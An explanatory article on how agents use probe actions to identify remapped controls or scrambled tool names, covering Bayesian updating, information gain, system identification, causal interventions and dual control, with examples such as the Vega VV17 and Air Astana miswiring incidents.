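# How agents use test actions to work out controls or tools that have changed

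## What is a changed action mapping, and what counts as a test action?

An agent, whether a person, a robot or a computer program, relies on knowing what each of its controls or tools does, but this can change without warning. Suppose a program is in a grid world, a simulated floor of squares where it moves one square at a time using the commands "left", "right", "up" and "down". Its goal is three squares to its left. It presses "left", as it has hundreds of times before, but moves one square to the right. The goal is now four squares away, and the agent has to choose its next command.

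An action mapping is the rule that links each command an agent can issue to the effect that command has. Written as a function, the old mapping had m(left) = one square to the left, and the new one has m(left) = one square to the right. A remapping changes this function but leaves the goal and the rest of the environment, such as the walls, the same. Nearly everything the agent has learned is therefore still true, and it only needs to relearn which key produces which movement.

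The effect of a command can depend on the situation, so the mapping is a function of both the state and the command. It has changed only when the same command, given in the same situation, has a different effect from before. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018), a study of how agents learn by watching others, gives the example of an agent hanging upside down, for which "move up" looks like "move down". If "up" always meant "towards the agent's head", the mapping has not changed.

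Designers of trained agents have mostly assumed that a given action does the same thing on every trial, apart from minor noise. Zeng, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Forward by Moving Backward*, call this the action-stability assumption and point out that it easily fails. A wet floor may carry a robot twice as far as intended, and a broken wheel may turn a forward movement into a rotation.

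### Kinds of change

The simplest remapping is a swap, or more generally a permutation, in which the same effects remain available but different commands produce them. The grid-world agent can still go left, but it has to press "right" to do so. A sign flip reverses the direction of a numerical command, so that +10 degrees of steering becomes −10. For an agent with only "left" and "right" keys, a flip and a swap are the same. Rescaling changes the size of a command's effect but not its direction.

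All of these can affect a robot at once. *ActionShift* (Attri), a benchmark for simulated robot arms, treats the mapping as a bundle of separate settings, including the order, signs and scales of the channels. Under these three settings, the movement on axis i equals sign(i) × scale(i) × the number the agent sent on channel p(i), where p is the permutation of the channels. Suppose an agent sends 0.2 for "right" and 0.5 for "forward", but the two channels are swapped, the first axis has a reversed sign and the second has a doubled scale. The arm then moves 0.5 to the left and 0.4 forward. No error message appears, because every number is valid. Other settings determine whether 0.1 means "move by 0.1" or "go to position 0.1", and whether the direction is relative to the robot's base or its hand.

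An agent calls software tools by name. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as "fn_d588" and reassigns some of the names between tasks. The mapping from tools to names is a bijection, meaning each tool has exactly one name and each name runs exactly one tool. So if a name now runs a different tool, the tool it used to run must have another name on the list, and an agent may be able to find it.

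*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) examines agents whose search tool, code executor or helper agent keeps its name but returns corrupted results. The correct search results have not moved to another command, so an agent can at best notice the fault and rely on something else. This fault is harder to notice than a file reader that suddenly lists network connections, because a wrong date looks normal when it is in the usual format. A disabled command's effect is also lost rather than moved, but a key that does nothing is easy to spot.

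### Delay and random failure

Delay is one of two other faults that can look like a remapping at first. Suppose each command takes effect one step late, and the agent pressed "right" just before it pressed "left". It will move right as it presses "left", as if someone had swapped the keys. If it then presses "left" again, it will move left if commands are delayed, but right if the keys are swapped. Delay also calls for a different remedy, because an agent that knows what its commands do must still plan around their lateness. In Attri's simulations, even a controller that had the true mapping failed most of its attempts when commands arrived two to four steps late.

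The other is random failure. Toh and colleagues test this separately from reassigned names, in a setting where each valid call has a 15% chance of returning a timeout message instead of its result. Retrying the same call is the right response to a timeout but not to a reassigned name. Here too, repetition distinguishes the two, since a working tool would time out three times in a row only about once in 300 attempts. Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction in a formula for their simulated robot. When commanded to move forward by a distance d, the robot travels d plus a drift that stays fixed for the whole episode and noise that differs at each step. A remapping is like the drift because an agent can learn it and use it.

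An agent's surroundings can also mislead it. Zeng and colleagues note that an agent trying to move while facing a wall may wrongly conclude that its "move" command has stopped working.

### What makes an action a test

A test action, which many papers call a probe, is an action chosen mainly for what its outcome will reveal about the mapping. The definition depends on the reason for the choice because almost any action may happen to be informative. The agent's first press of "left" revealed that something had changed, but it wasn't a test because the agent pressed the key to reach its goal. A test can also reveal nothing, for instance when the agent tries a key while a wall blocks its way.

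Test actions are closely related to epistemic actions, a concept from cognitive science. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied players of Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill rows. Some moves did not bring a piece closer to a good position. For example, a player might shift a piece left and then straight back, which leaves the game unchanged but may give the player information. Kirsh and Maglio used the term "epistemic actions" for actions whose primary function is to improve the player's own thinking by saving memory, saving mental steps or making mistakes less likely. They contrasted these with "pragmatic" actions, which bring the agent physically closer to its goal. The same contrast applies to test actions, but epistemic actions are a wider category that also includes tying a string round a finger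 as a reminder.

Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, objected that the two categories overlap so heavily that they may not both be types of action in the same sense. This is a problem for sorting movements into two groups, but much less so for a definition based on reasons, since one press can serve two purposes and "mainly" only asks which of them decided the choice. A record of keypresses doesn't show the agent's reasons, but it helps to ask whether the agent would have made the same move if it had already known the mapping. For example, an agent that knew the mapping and had a goal to its left would not have stepped up and then down again.

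### Four ways to respond

The agent that pressed "left" and now stands four squares from its goal might press "right" to test whether the two keys have swapped. It moves one square to the left, concludes that they have, and presses "right" three more times to reach the goal. The change has added two presses. Because the test also happened to move the agent towards the goal, an onlooker who saw only that press could not tell it from a lucky guess.

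If the agent persists, it presses "left" again and ends up five squares away, then six, and keeps pressing even after it reaches the far wall. Persisting means continuing to act on the old mapping after outcomes have contradicted it. Toh and colleagues call this belief inertia and measure it by counting stale calls, which are calls that use a tool name with the meaning it had before the change.

The number of times an agent can reasonably repeat a failed action before it is persisting depends on its belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the mappings it treats as possible. Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure of the old mapping and gives 1% to a swap of left and right, and that its controls slip and move it the opposite way one time in 20. Moving right after pressing "left" is then 19 times as likely under the swap (95% against 5%), so each such outcome multiplies the odds of a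 swap by 19. After the first, the probability of a swap is only 16%, so pressing "left" again is sensible and may even be a test of whether the first outcome was a fluke. The probability rises to 78% after the second and about 99% after the third. If the agent still presses "left" to go left after that, it is persisting.

Flailing means varying actions without regard to what earlier outcomes have shown. Suppose an agent presses "up", then "right", which moves it one square left, then "left", which moves it back, then "down", then "left" again. The second press showed that "right" moves the agent left, but the later presses make no use of this. Exhaustive search, in which an agent tries every command in turn, is harder to classify. It is a slow but legitimate way of testing if the agent knows no better method, but it starts to become flailing when earlier results point to a particular command.

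Finally, the agent may give up after a press or two and report that it cannot reach the goal. This is easy to identify in Toh and colleagues' experiments because the agents have a command that ends the session early. Stopping is not always a failure, though. Attri's *ActionABI* describes a program that infers what the numbers in old robot recordings meant and gives no answer when two readings fit the data equally well. That program has only the recordings and cannot run a test, whereas the grid-world agent quits when it could still try another key.

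### Policies and world models

All four responses come from a policy, the learned or written rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. A policy can be as simple as "If the goal is to the left, press 'left'", which is complete for one row of squares. An agent following this policy will persist forever after a swap, because the policy doesn't depend on how earlier presses turned out.

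A world model is an internal representation that predicts what would follow from each possible action. *Constructing the world* (2017), a thesis on how people learn about cause and effect, describes people as building causal models that they use for prediction, explanation, planning and control. Model-based reasoning is choosing actions by consulting such a model, as opposed to repeating responses that were rewarded before. After a remapping, an agent with a world model can correct the part about its keys and still use its knowledge of walls and distances to plan a route. An agent that has only stored a rewarded response for each square may have to relearn those responses square by square. Behaviour alone does not show which kind of agent is acting, because an agent programmed with the rule "if a press takes you the wrong way, try the opposite key" would make the same moves as the tester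 above without predicting anything.

### Where the question comes from

Three research traditions have worked on parts of this problem. System identification, an engineering discipline, infers how a system responds from chosen inputs and measured outputs. Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, calls it both an art and a science. In dual control, the controller must also steer the system while learning how it responds. Feldbaum (1960) introduced the idea in *Dual control theory. I*, and Feldbaum (1964), in *On a class of dual control learning systems*, described a controller that combines trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the system to the required state. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) calls these two jobs probing and directing. Active causal learning is a tradition in psychology.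 In a typical experiment, Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink, in *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, paid people to work out which parts of an unfamiliar system affected which others, and let them choose their own interventions.

### Changed mappings in practice

Software changes often, and Toh and colleagues modelled their reassigned names on updates and on migrations from one programming interface to another. The software that carries a command can also alter it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* that this happened to 12.0% of the shell commands containing code, escape sequences or long text that the coding agent Claude Code issued in real working sessions. In robotics, the problem often starts with inconsistent conventions. Attri audited 35 public robot datasets and found at least five ways of encoding the gripper command. For example, the number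 1 means "open" in the ALOHA data and "close" in the Open X-Embodiment collection.

A reversed sign is especially dangerous in a system that steers by correcting its own errors, because each correction then makes the error larger. In November 2020, a Vega rocket and its two satellites were lost after the upper stage ignited eight minutes into the flight. According to ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020), the inquiry found that workers had wrongly connected the control lines of the actuators that steer the stage, which inverted the steering commands. The checks between assembly and final acceptance had not caught the mistake.

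Two years earlier, maintenance staff in Portugal had reconnected the aileron cables of an Air Astana Embraer 190 the wrong way round. Ailerons are the hinged panels on the wings that make an aircraft roll, so the pilots' roll control now worked in reverse. FlightGlobal reports that investigators suggested the crew missed the clues because they were familiar with the routine and expected all to be well. In the air, they had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and at one point considered ditching in the sea. They regained enough control to land nearly two hours after take-off.

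## How few test actions can identify a new mapping?

An agent with four movement keys needs at most three test actions to learn a reshuffled mapping, if each key always moves it in the same direction. There are 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) to pair four keys with four directions. If the agent presses "left" and moves right, six possible mappings remain. It then presses "up" and moves down, which leaves two, and presses "right" and moves left, which leaves one. The agent now knows, without pressing "down", that it will move up. Two presses are not enough to distinguish all 24 mappings, because they have only 12 possible pairs of outcomes (4 × 3).

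One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and doubling the number of possibilities adds another bit, so 24 equally likely mappings amount to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.58 bits. The first press has four equally likely outcomes and removes 2 bits. The second has three, because one direction is already taken, and removes 1.58 bits. The third has two and removes the last bit.

By the same reasoning, an agent facing 28 completely scrambled tool names would have about 98 bits of uncertainty to remove and could need 27 calls. It would need far fewer if it knew that only a few names had moved, because each time it found a displaced tool, it could test that tool's original name next.

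The number of tests needed can depend more on what the agent knows about the kind of change than on the number of commands. If the only possibilities are that the keys are normal or that left and right have swapped, one press of "left" or "right" identifies the mapping. Pressing "up" doesn't help, because the agent moves up in both cases. A test is useful when the remaining possible mappings would produce different outcomes.

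### Updating beliefs when the controls slip

As in the earlier example, a single outcome is less conclusive if the controls sometimes slip. Suppose each press moves the agent in the mapped direction 90% of the time and in each of the other three directions 3.3% of the time. The agent initially assigns a 5% probability to a left-right swap and 95% to the normal mapping. It presses "left" and moves right.

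Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each mapping m after the agent has issued command a and seen outcome o:

P(m | o, a) = P(o | m, a) × P(m) / P(o | a)

The numerator is the probability of the outcome under a given mapping, multiplied by the probability of that mapping before the test. For the swap this is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and for the normal mapping it is 0.033 × 0.95 = 0.032. The denominator is the sum of the two, so the probability of a swap is 0.045 / 0.077, or about 59%. If the agent presses "left" a second time and moves right again, the probability rises to about 97%. If it moves left instead, the two outcomes cancel out and the probability returns to 5%. If it moves up, the probability stays at 59%, because a slip upwards is equally likely under both mappings.

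The agent can also work out in advance how much a press is likely to teach it. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to do this for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. The measure builds on Claude Shannon's work on information, in which the uncertainty, or entropy, of a belief is H = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m). The expected information gain of a command is the agent's present entropy minus the entropy it expects to have after seeing the outcome:

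EIG(a) = H(m) − Σ P(o | a) × H(m | o, a)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. If the agent gives a swap a 5% probability, its entropy is only 0.29 bits, because it is already fairly sure of the mapping. Pressing "left" would remove all of this uncertainty if the controls never slipped, and has an expected gain of 0.17 bits if they slip 10% of the time. Pressing "up" has an expected gain of zero in either case.

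An unexpected outcome makes the agent less certain. At a probability of 59%, the entropy of its belief is 0.98 bits, and the expected gain from pressing "left" again is 0.71 bits, about four times the expected gain from the first press. So an agent that repeats a press immediately after an unexpected outcome may be choosing its most informative action.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent formula, in which the expected gain is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the mapping. The subtraction matters because an outcome can be unpredictable without being informative. If a broken key moves the agent at random under every mapping, the agent can't predict the outcome, but pressing the key reveals nothing about the mapping. In the 24-mapping case, the outcome of the first press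 has 2 bits of uncertainty, but 0.63 of these come from slipping, so the expected gain is 1.37 bits. No later press can have a higher expected gain, so three presses are no longer enough to remove the 4.58 bits of uncertainty about the mapping.

An agent can also aim to learn only part of the mapping. Rainforth and colleagues note that one can define an expected gain for almost any quantity of interest. An agent that only has to go left can stop testing once it finds the key that moves it left.

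The simplest strategy is greedy: at each step, choose the test with the highest expected gain. This works well for the four keys, where every untried key is equally informative. It isn't always best, because a less informative test may lead to a much more informative one. *Sample Efficient Active Learning of Causal Trees* shows that, for one class of cause-and-effect problems, the greedy strategy can need exponentially more experiments than necessary.

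### Continuous controls

A robot arm receives numbers rather than key presses, so there are infinitely many possible mappings. If the movement is proportional to the command, however, the mapping reduces to a table of numbers, the matrix B:

change of state = B × command

Each column of B is the movement produced by sending 1 on one channel and 0 on the others. For the arm with swapped channels in the previous section, sending 1 for "right" moves the arm 2 forward, and sending 1 for "forward" moves it 1 to the left. The command (0.2, 0.5) moved it 0.4 forward and 0.5 to the left.

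That outcome alone does not identify B, because the same movement would occur if the channels were in their normal order but the first had a scale of −2.5 and the second a scale of 0.8. Sending (0.4, 1.0) would not help, because doubling the command doubles the movement under both mappings. Sending (1, 0) would distinguish them, because the arm would move 2 forward under the true mapping but 2.5 to the left under the other.

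In general, the agent needs as many independent commands as there are channels, so an arm with seven channels needs seven. Commands are independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With fewer independent commands, the agent leaves some combination of channels untested and can't work out from the observed movements how B maps that combination. If the measurements are noisy, the agent needs more commands and can choose the B that best fits the measurements, usually by least squares.

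Prior knowledge can again reduce the number of test actions needed. Suppose an agent with three channels knows that only their order and signs may have changed, not their scales, which leaves 48 possible mappings. It sends (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and measures a movement of (−0.2, 0.3, 0.1). Because the three numbers differ in size, the agent can tell from this single command where each channel went and which sign changed. The four-key agent can't do this because it can only press one key at a time.

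Many systems also move by themselves, as a drifting boat does. Engineers usually write this as

next state = A × state + B × command

where A describes what happens without any command. A remapping leaves A unchanged, so an agent that already knows A can subtract its contribution and solve for B as before. An agent that knows neither has to estimate both from a record of its inputs and the outputs that followed, which is the task that Ljung (1998), in *System Identification*, treats at length.

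The inputs in such a record must vary enough over time. An input sequence is persistently exciting of order L if no fixed weighted sum of L consecutive commands is zero throughout the record. A constant command fails at order 2, because the difference between consecutive commands is always zero. Suppose part of a command takes effect after one step and part after two, and an agent sends 0.3 at every step. The agent can measure the total effect, but can't tell how much comes from each delay. Changing the command once during the record is enough to separate the two parts.

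The definition also sets a minimum length for the record. With m channels, a window of L consecutive commands contains m × L numbers. The record must contain at least m × L such windows, which takes at least (m + 1)L − 1 steps. For two channels and order 3 (L = 3), the minimum is eight steps.

Willems' fundamental lemma shows that a single experiment can capture all the behaviour of a linear system if the input is varied enough, or "persistently exciting", and the commands can steer the system to any state. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives the required order of excitation as L plus the number of state variables, if the aim is to describe every possible trajectory of L steps. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) points out that the lemma holds exactly only without noise. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension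 to Multiple Datasets* (van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues, 2020) proves that several short records work as well as one continuous record if together they are exciting enough. This would suit a robot that has to stop every few steps to avoid a collision.

### Why reaching the goal may not reveal the mapping

An agent can collect plenty of data while pursuing its goal and still not learn the full mapping. In the grid world, this happens because the agent doesn't try every key. Once it has found that "left" moves it right and "right" moves it left, it can reach a goal on its left without learning whether "up" and "down" have also swapped.

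An agent may be unable to identify a new mapping if it chooses each command by a fixed rule from what it measures. Engineers call this operating in closed loop, because the measurement determines the command and the command affects the next measurement. Suppose a robot is 8 cm to one side of its path and always commands a correction of half its current distance. Its distance falls to 4 cm, then 2, then 1. Two explanations fit these numbers equally well. The more natural one is that the robot stays where it is unless commanded, and its commands work normally. The other is that the robot would return to the path in a single step without a command, and its commands push it the wrong way. From 8 cm it would return to 0, but the reversed command pushes it back out to 4. Repeating the manoeuvre with the same rule would not show the robot even which way its commands push it.

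*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) gives the general form of this problem. Its example is the system y(t) + a·y(t−1) = b·u(t−1) + e(t), where y is the measurement, e is random disturbance and u is the command, set by the rule u(t) = g·y(t). If a and b are the true values, then a + γg and b + γ fit the data equally well for any number γ, so a good fit does not show that the estimates are correct. The data determine only the combination bg − a. Knowing g does not help, and neither does collecting more data under the same rule.

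One solution is for the agent to keep its old value of a and solve for b, which works if it is right to assume that only its controls have changed. Another is to change the feedback rule. If the robot corrects by a quarter of its distance instead of a half, it should move from 8 cm to 6 cm under the natural explanation and to 2 cm under the other. Gustavsson and colleagues showed that two suitably different rules are enough for any linear system with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. A third solution is to add to the commands a test signal that does not depend on the measurements. If there are as many independent test signals as inputs, the system is identifiable whatever the feedback rule.

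Sometimes the agent needs none of these. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) gives the exact conditions under which a single fixed rule, with no added signal, is enough for systems with one input and one output. Roughly, the rule must be complex enough, or the delay long enough, that the command doesn't just repeat information already in the model. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* extended such conditions to systems with several inputs and outputs.

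But acting on feedback can also help learning. Gustavsson and colleagues looked for the most informative experiment on a simple system with a limit on how much its output could vary. The best experiments either used feedback to keep the output steady and used the rest of the allowed variation for a test signal, or alternated between two feedback rules. Except in a special case, no experiment without feedback was as informative.

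### Commands as interventions

Research on causal learning also helps explain why an independent test signal is useful. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. Murphy points out in *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure* that "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" can fit the same observations equally well, even with unlimited data, but imply different outcomes for Y when someone sets X. A robot whose commands always follow from its measurements is much like a passive observer. It intervenes when it issues a command that doesn't depend on those measurements.

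Murphy's method chooses interventions by expected information gain, though under another name. The program keeps a probability for each possible network of causes, calculates how uncertain it expects to be after each intervention, and picks the one that leaves the least uncertainty. On simulated networks of five and eight variables, it found the structure much faster than programs that intervened at random or only watched. On a network of 12 variables it did no better than random choice, which Murphy attributed to approximations in the calculation. The program that only watched was slightly better at first at predicting what the eight-variable network would do when left alone, but worse at predicting the effects of interventions, which an agent needs to predict in order to use its controls.

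An agent may need far fewer experiments if it can set several variables at once. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that finding all the causal relations among N variables can take N − 1 experiments if each sets a single variable, but only log₂(N) + 1 if each can set any number of variables. For eight variables, that is seven experiments versus four. The proof assumes no hidden causes or feedback cycles, and enough data from each experiment to show which variables are related.

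Testing several controls at once can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose eight unlabelled switches each control a different one of eight lamps. Trying the switches one at a time takes seven tests, since the eighth lamp follows by elimination. Three tests are enough if each one turns on four switches. The first test uses any four, the second uses two of those and two of the others, and the third uses one switch from each pair that the first two tests haven't told apart. Each lamp then has its own pattern of on and off across the three tests, which matches the pattern of exactly one switch.

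Causal learning methods usually assume that the experimenter knows which variable each intervention sets, but after a remapping the agent doesn't know this. In *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, Eaton and Murphy dropped the assumption by treating each intervention as a variable of its own and inferring which others it affects. An intervention may affect several variables at once, just as one channel may move an arm along two axes. In simulations, their program learned the structure almost as well as when it was given the targets of each intervention. The method requires each intervention to change only some parts of the system. Otherwise, data collected under one intervention couldn't be used to learn about the system under another. A remapping meets a similar condition because walls and distances stay the same.

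### When the true mapping is not in the hypothesis set

All the counts above assume that the true mapping is in the hypothesis set, the set of mappings that the agent treats as possible. If it isn't, the model is misspecified, and more data may not correct the agent.

Suppose the agent considers only the normal mapping and a left-right swap, but three keys have changed places, so that "left" moves it right, "right" moves it up and "up" moves it left. It presses "left" twice, moves right both times and becomes 97% sure of a swap. It then presses "right" to go left, but moves up. Under either mapping it considers, this can only be a slip, with a probability of 3.3%, so Bayes' rule leaves its belief at 97%. After five such presses the belief is still 97%, even though the probability of five upward slips in a row is about one in 24 million. The agent keeps using the wrong mapping it adopted after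 the change, and because it is nearly certain, it expects to learn little from further tests.

This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the mappings in the set with one another. One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". If the agent gives 1% to the possibility that its keys now move it in any direction with equal probability, three upward moves in a row raise that 1% to 81%. The agent still doesn't know the new mapping, but it has a reason to add more mappings to the set.

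Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that when none of the hypotheses considered is true, belief concentrates, under certain conditions, on those closest to the truth, measured by how well they predict the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already shown that belief may never settle on one hypothesis if several are equally close.

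When an agent chooses its own actions, its choices also affect which hypothesis looks closest. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) describes a seller who considers two demand curves, both wrong. One implies that a high price is best and the other that a low price is best. At the high price, the seller expects a profit of 1 under the first curve and −3 under the second, but earns −1.3 on average. This is closer to −3, so the seller's belief shifts towards the second curve. At the low price, the reverse happens. A patient seller, who values the information each price may provide, keeps switching between the two prices forever. An impatient seller settles on a middle price that gives no evidence for either curve, and remains undecided. An agent that considered two wrong mappings could alternate between them in the same way, and would look aimless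 even though it took account of every outcome.

A wrong assumption about noise is also misspecification, as *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes. If the four-key agent believes its controls slip 1% of the time when the true rate is 10%, one contrary outcome raises its belief in a swap from 5% to 94%. With the correct rate, its belief would rise to only 59%.

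A wrong model also affects which tests the agent chooses. Rainforth and colleagues warn that a program that maximises expected information gain under such a model can keep repeating similar tests. If it assumes a straight-line relationship, for example, it will always test at the two ends of the range, where a slope is easiest to measure. A robot that did this would send only full-strength commands and never discover that its motors don't respond to very small ones.

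The best test for choosing between known mappings may therefore be a poor test of whether the set is complete. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes separate measures for the two purposes, one of which gives higher scores to experiments that would detect a failure of the model. For the agent that considers only a left-right swap, pressing "up" has an expected information gain of zero, because both of its mappings predict that it will move up. If it keeps moving left instead, both mappings must be wrong.

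## When is a test action worth its cost?

A test action takes time and may put the agent at risk, so an informative test isn't always worth making. Suppose the grid-world agent has to go left and there is a ledge on its right. It assigns probability p to "left" and "right" having been swapped and considers no other change. If it presses the wrong key, it falls and receives a penalty of 10. It can also detour to a safe square first and try a key there, which carries a penalty of 2 and shows for certain whether the keys are swapped.

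If the agent acts at once, it should press the key that is more likely to move it left. It will be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so its expected loss is

10 × min(p, 1 − p)

A test replaces this loss with a fixed loss of 2, so it is worthwhile when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that gives a swap a 5% probability expects to lose 0.5 by acting at once and should not test. If an unexpected outcome has raised the probability to 59%, the agent expects to lose 4.1 by acting at once and should test.

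The expected loss from acting at once is also the most the agent should give up to learn the mapping. Decision theorists call this amount the expected value of perfect information. It differs from expected information gain, which measures how much an agent learns but not whether the knowledge is useful. The teaching slide *Value-of-Information* states that information has no value if it will not change the decision. For example, if the goal is straight up, pressing "left" at p = 0.5 would remove one bit of uncertainty, but the agent would press "up" whatever it learned.

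The agent can therefore leave a question open until the answer affects what it does, and it may learn the answer in the meantime without a test. But it has to look further ahead than its next move. If its route goes up and then left along the ledge, and the only square where it can test safely is at the start, it should test before it sets off.

### Why a separate test may be unnecessary

On flat ground, a wrong move wastes only two presses, one in the wrong direction and one to come back. The expected loss from acting at once is 2 × min(p, 1 − p) presses, which is never more than 1, so a separate test that uses two presses is never worthwhile. The first move towards the goal reveals the mapping just as well as a press made only to test it.

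Skipping separate tests is therefore not in itself a failure. An agent on flat ground that presses its best guess and changes keys if it moves the wrong way has done as well as it could. The same behaviour beside the ledge at p = 0.5 would be a mistake, because the expected loss is 5, compared with 2 for a test. An observer needs to know how much an agent loses from errors and from tests in a task before counting missing tests against it.

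### When to stop testing

A test is worth less when its result can be wrong. Suppose the safe square is slippery, and a press there moves the agent the opposite way one time in ten. If the agent trusts the result, it still has a 10% chance of pressing the wrong key beside the ledge, which means an average loss of 1. The test is now worth doing only when p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

An agent that starts at p = 0.5 is 90% sure of the mapping after one such test. It still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, but even a perfect second test would save only 1 and cost 2, so the agent should stop and act. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies the same rule to people searching documents for evidence. They should keep reading only while the expected improvement in their decision exceeds the cost of reading. A robot controller can likewise stop testing when its expected regret,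 the loss it expects from not knowing the mapping, is small enough.

However, an agent that weighs only the next test against its cost can stop too early. Suppose a slippery test costs only 0.1 and the agent gives a swap a 5% probability. One result pointing to a swap would raise this to 32%, which isn't enough to change the agent's choice of key, so a single test has no value on its own. Two such results would raise it to 81%, which is enough. If the agent tests once, and tests again only if the first result points to a swap, its expected cost, including the tests, falls from 0.50 without testing to 0.30.

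The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this kind in the 1940s. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes the solution for a single decision-maker, which has two cut-offs. The agent gathers information while its belief is between the cut-offs and acts as soon as its belief is beyond either one. If information costs too much, there is no middle range and the agent acts on its initial belief. In the ledge example, this happens when a perfect test costs more than 5. The best choice depends on the agent's current belief and not on how long it has been testing, so having already run tests is no reason to run more.

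### Dual control

In Feldbaum's theory of dual control, each command affects both the state of the system and what the controller will know when it chooses the next command. *Dual control theory. II* (Feldbaum, 1960) derived a general algorithm for the best balance between these two effects, and *Dual control theory. IV* (Feldbaum, 1961) extended it to systems with memory and several inputs and outputs. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) distinguished "accidental" learning, a by-product of ordinary control, from "deliberate" learning, in which the controller takes into account how its present command will affect later measurements.

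Many controllers don't take test actions. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) defines a certainty-equivalent controller as one that acts as if its current estimate of the unknown quantity were correct. A cautious controller also accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate, and usually sends smaller commands as a result.

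Suppose a robot is a distance x from its path, and a command u moves it by b × u. The controller's average estimate of b is μ, with variance σ², and U is the price of effort. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give formulas for both controllers, which in this case become:

certainty-equivalent: u = −μx / (U + μ²)

cautious: u = −μx / (U + μ² + σ²)

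Suppose the robot is 8 cm from the path and there is no penalty on effort (U = 0). Its controls are either normal (b = 1) or reversed (b = −1), and it assigns a 40% probability to their being reversed, so μ is 0.2 and σ² is 0.96. The certainty-equivalent controller sends −40 because it estimates that each unit of command moves the robot only 0.2 cm. The robot ends up 32 cm beyond the path if its controls are normal and 48 cm away on the original side if they are reversed. Klenske and Hennig note that such overshoots are common at the start and after a system's parameters change. The cautious controller sends −1.6, which leaves the robot 6.4 cm from the path if its controls are normal and 9.6 cm away if they are reversed.

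The cautious formula is optimal if only one command remains, but with more to come, it can prevent the robot from ever learning how its controls work. If the two mappings are equally likely, μ is zero, so the cautious command is also zero. The robot doesn't move, learns nothing and sends zero again at the next step. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

A controller that plans two steps ahead can avoid this. It sends −1, and the robot moves to 7 cm or 9 cm. The direction of the move shows which mapping applies, so the next command can take the robot exactly to its path. If the penalty after each command is the squared distance from the path, the cautious controller's penalty is 64 both times, or 128 in total. The testing controller's penalty averages 65 after the first command and is zero after the second. An even smaller test would lower the penalty here, but if the measurements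 were noisy, it might be too small to show which way the robot had moved.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, compared several controllers on seven versions of a two-command problem, with 10,000 simulated runs for each. In one version, a constant force pushed the system away from its target, and the controller started with no information about whether its commands would help or hurt. The certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers both sent zero as their first command, and their average cost was 24.10. The best first command was 1.67, which reduced the cost to 17.60. A practical approximation to dual control sent 2.40, for a cost of 18.70.

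In the other six versions, the controller started with some idea of the direction in which its commands worked. The cautious controller did better than the dual approximation in all six, and its cost was within 0.5% of the best possible in five. Its ordinary commands already provided most of the information it needed. Bar-Shalom and Tse also attributed its success to the short horizon, since a controller with only one more command to send can make little use of extra information.

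In their analysis, testing and caution conflict. A larger first command gives a better estimate of b, which reduces later penalties, but it also makes the robot's next position less predictable because the controller doesn't know b exactly. The best command balances these two effects against the ordinary penalties for distance and effort.

Certainty equivalence is optimal in a standard control problem with known linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, where commands don't affect how accurately the controller can estimate the system's state. After a remapping, commands do affect what the controller can learn. In the model that Wang and colleagues study, which has measurement noise of variance 1, a command u reduces the variance of the estimate from P to P / (1 + Pu²). With P = 1, a command of 3 reduces it to 0.1 and a command of zero leaves it unchanged. Even so, Wang and colleagues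 show that certainty equivalence can remain the best choice at a given step if the expected future cost does not depend on the command, because a test command would then improve the estimate without reducing that cost.

It may also be best to delay a test. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives a controller that guards against the worst case among possible mappings, including reversed ones. In a simulation of an unstable system, it sent no command for the first three steps because exploration was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its command for one step and quickly learned the mapping. Someone who watched only the first three steps would have missed this test. Once such a controller has enough data, it becomes certainty-equivalent, meaning that it acts as if its estimate of the mapping were correct.

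### Treating belief as part of the state

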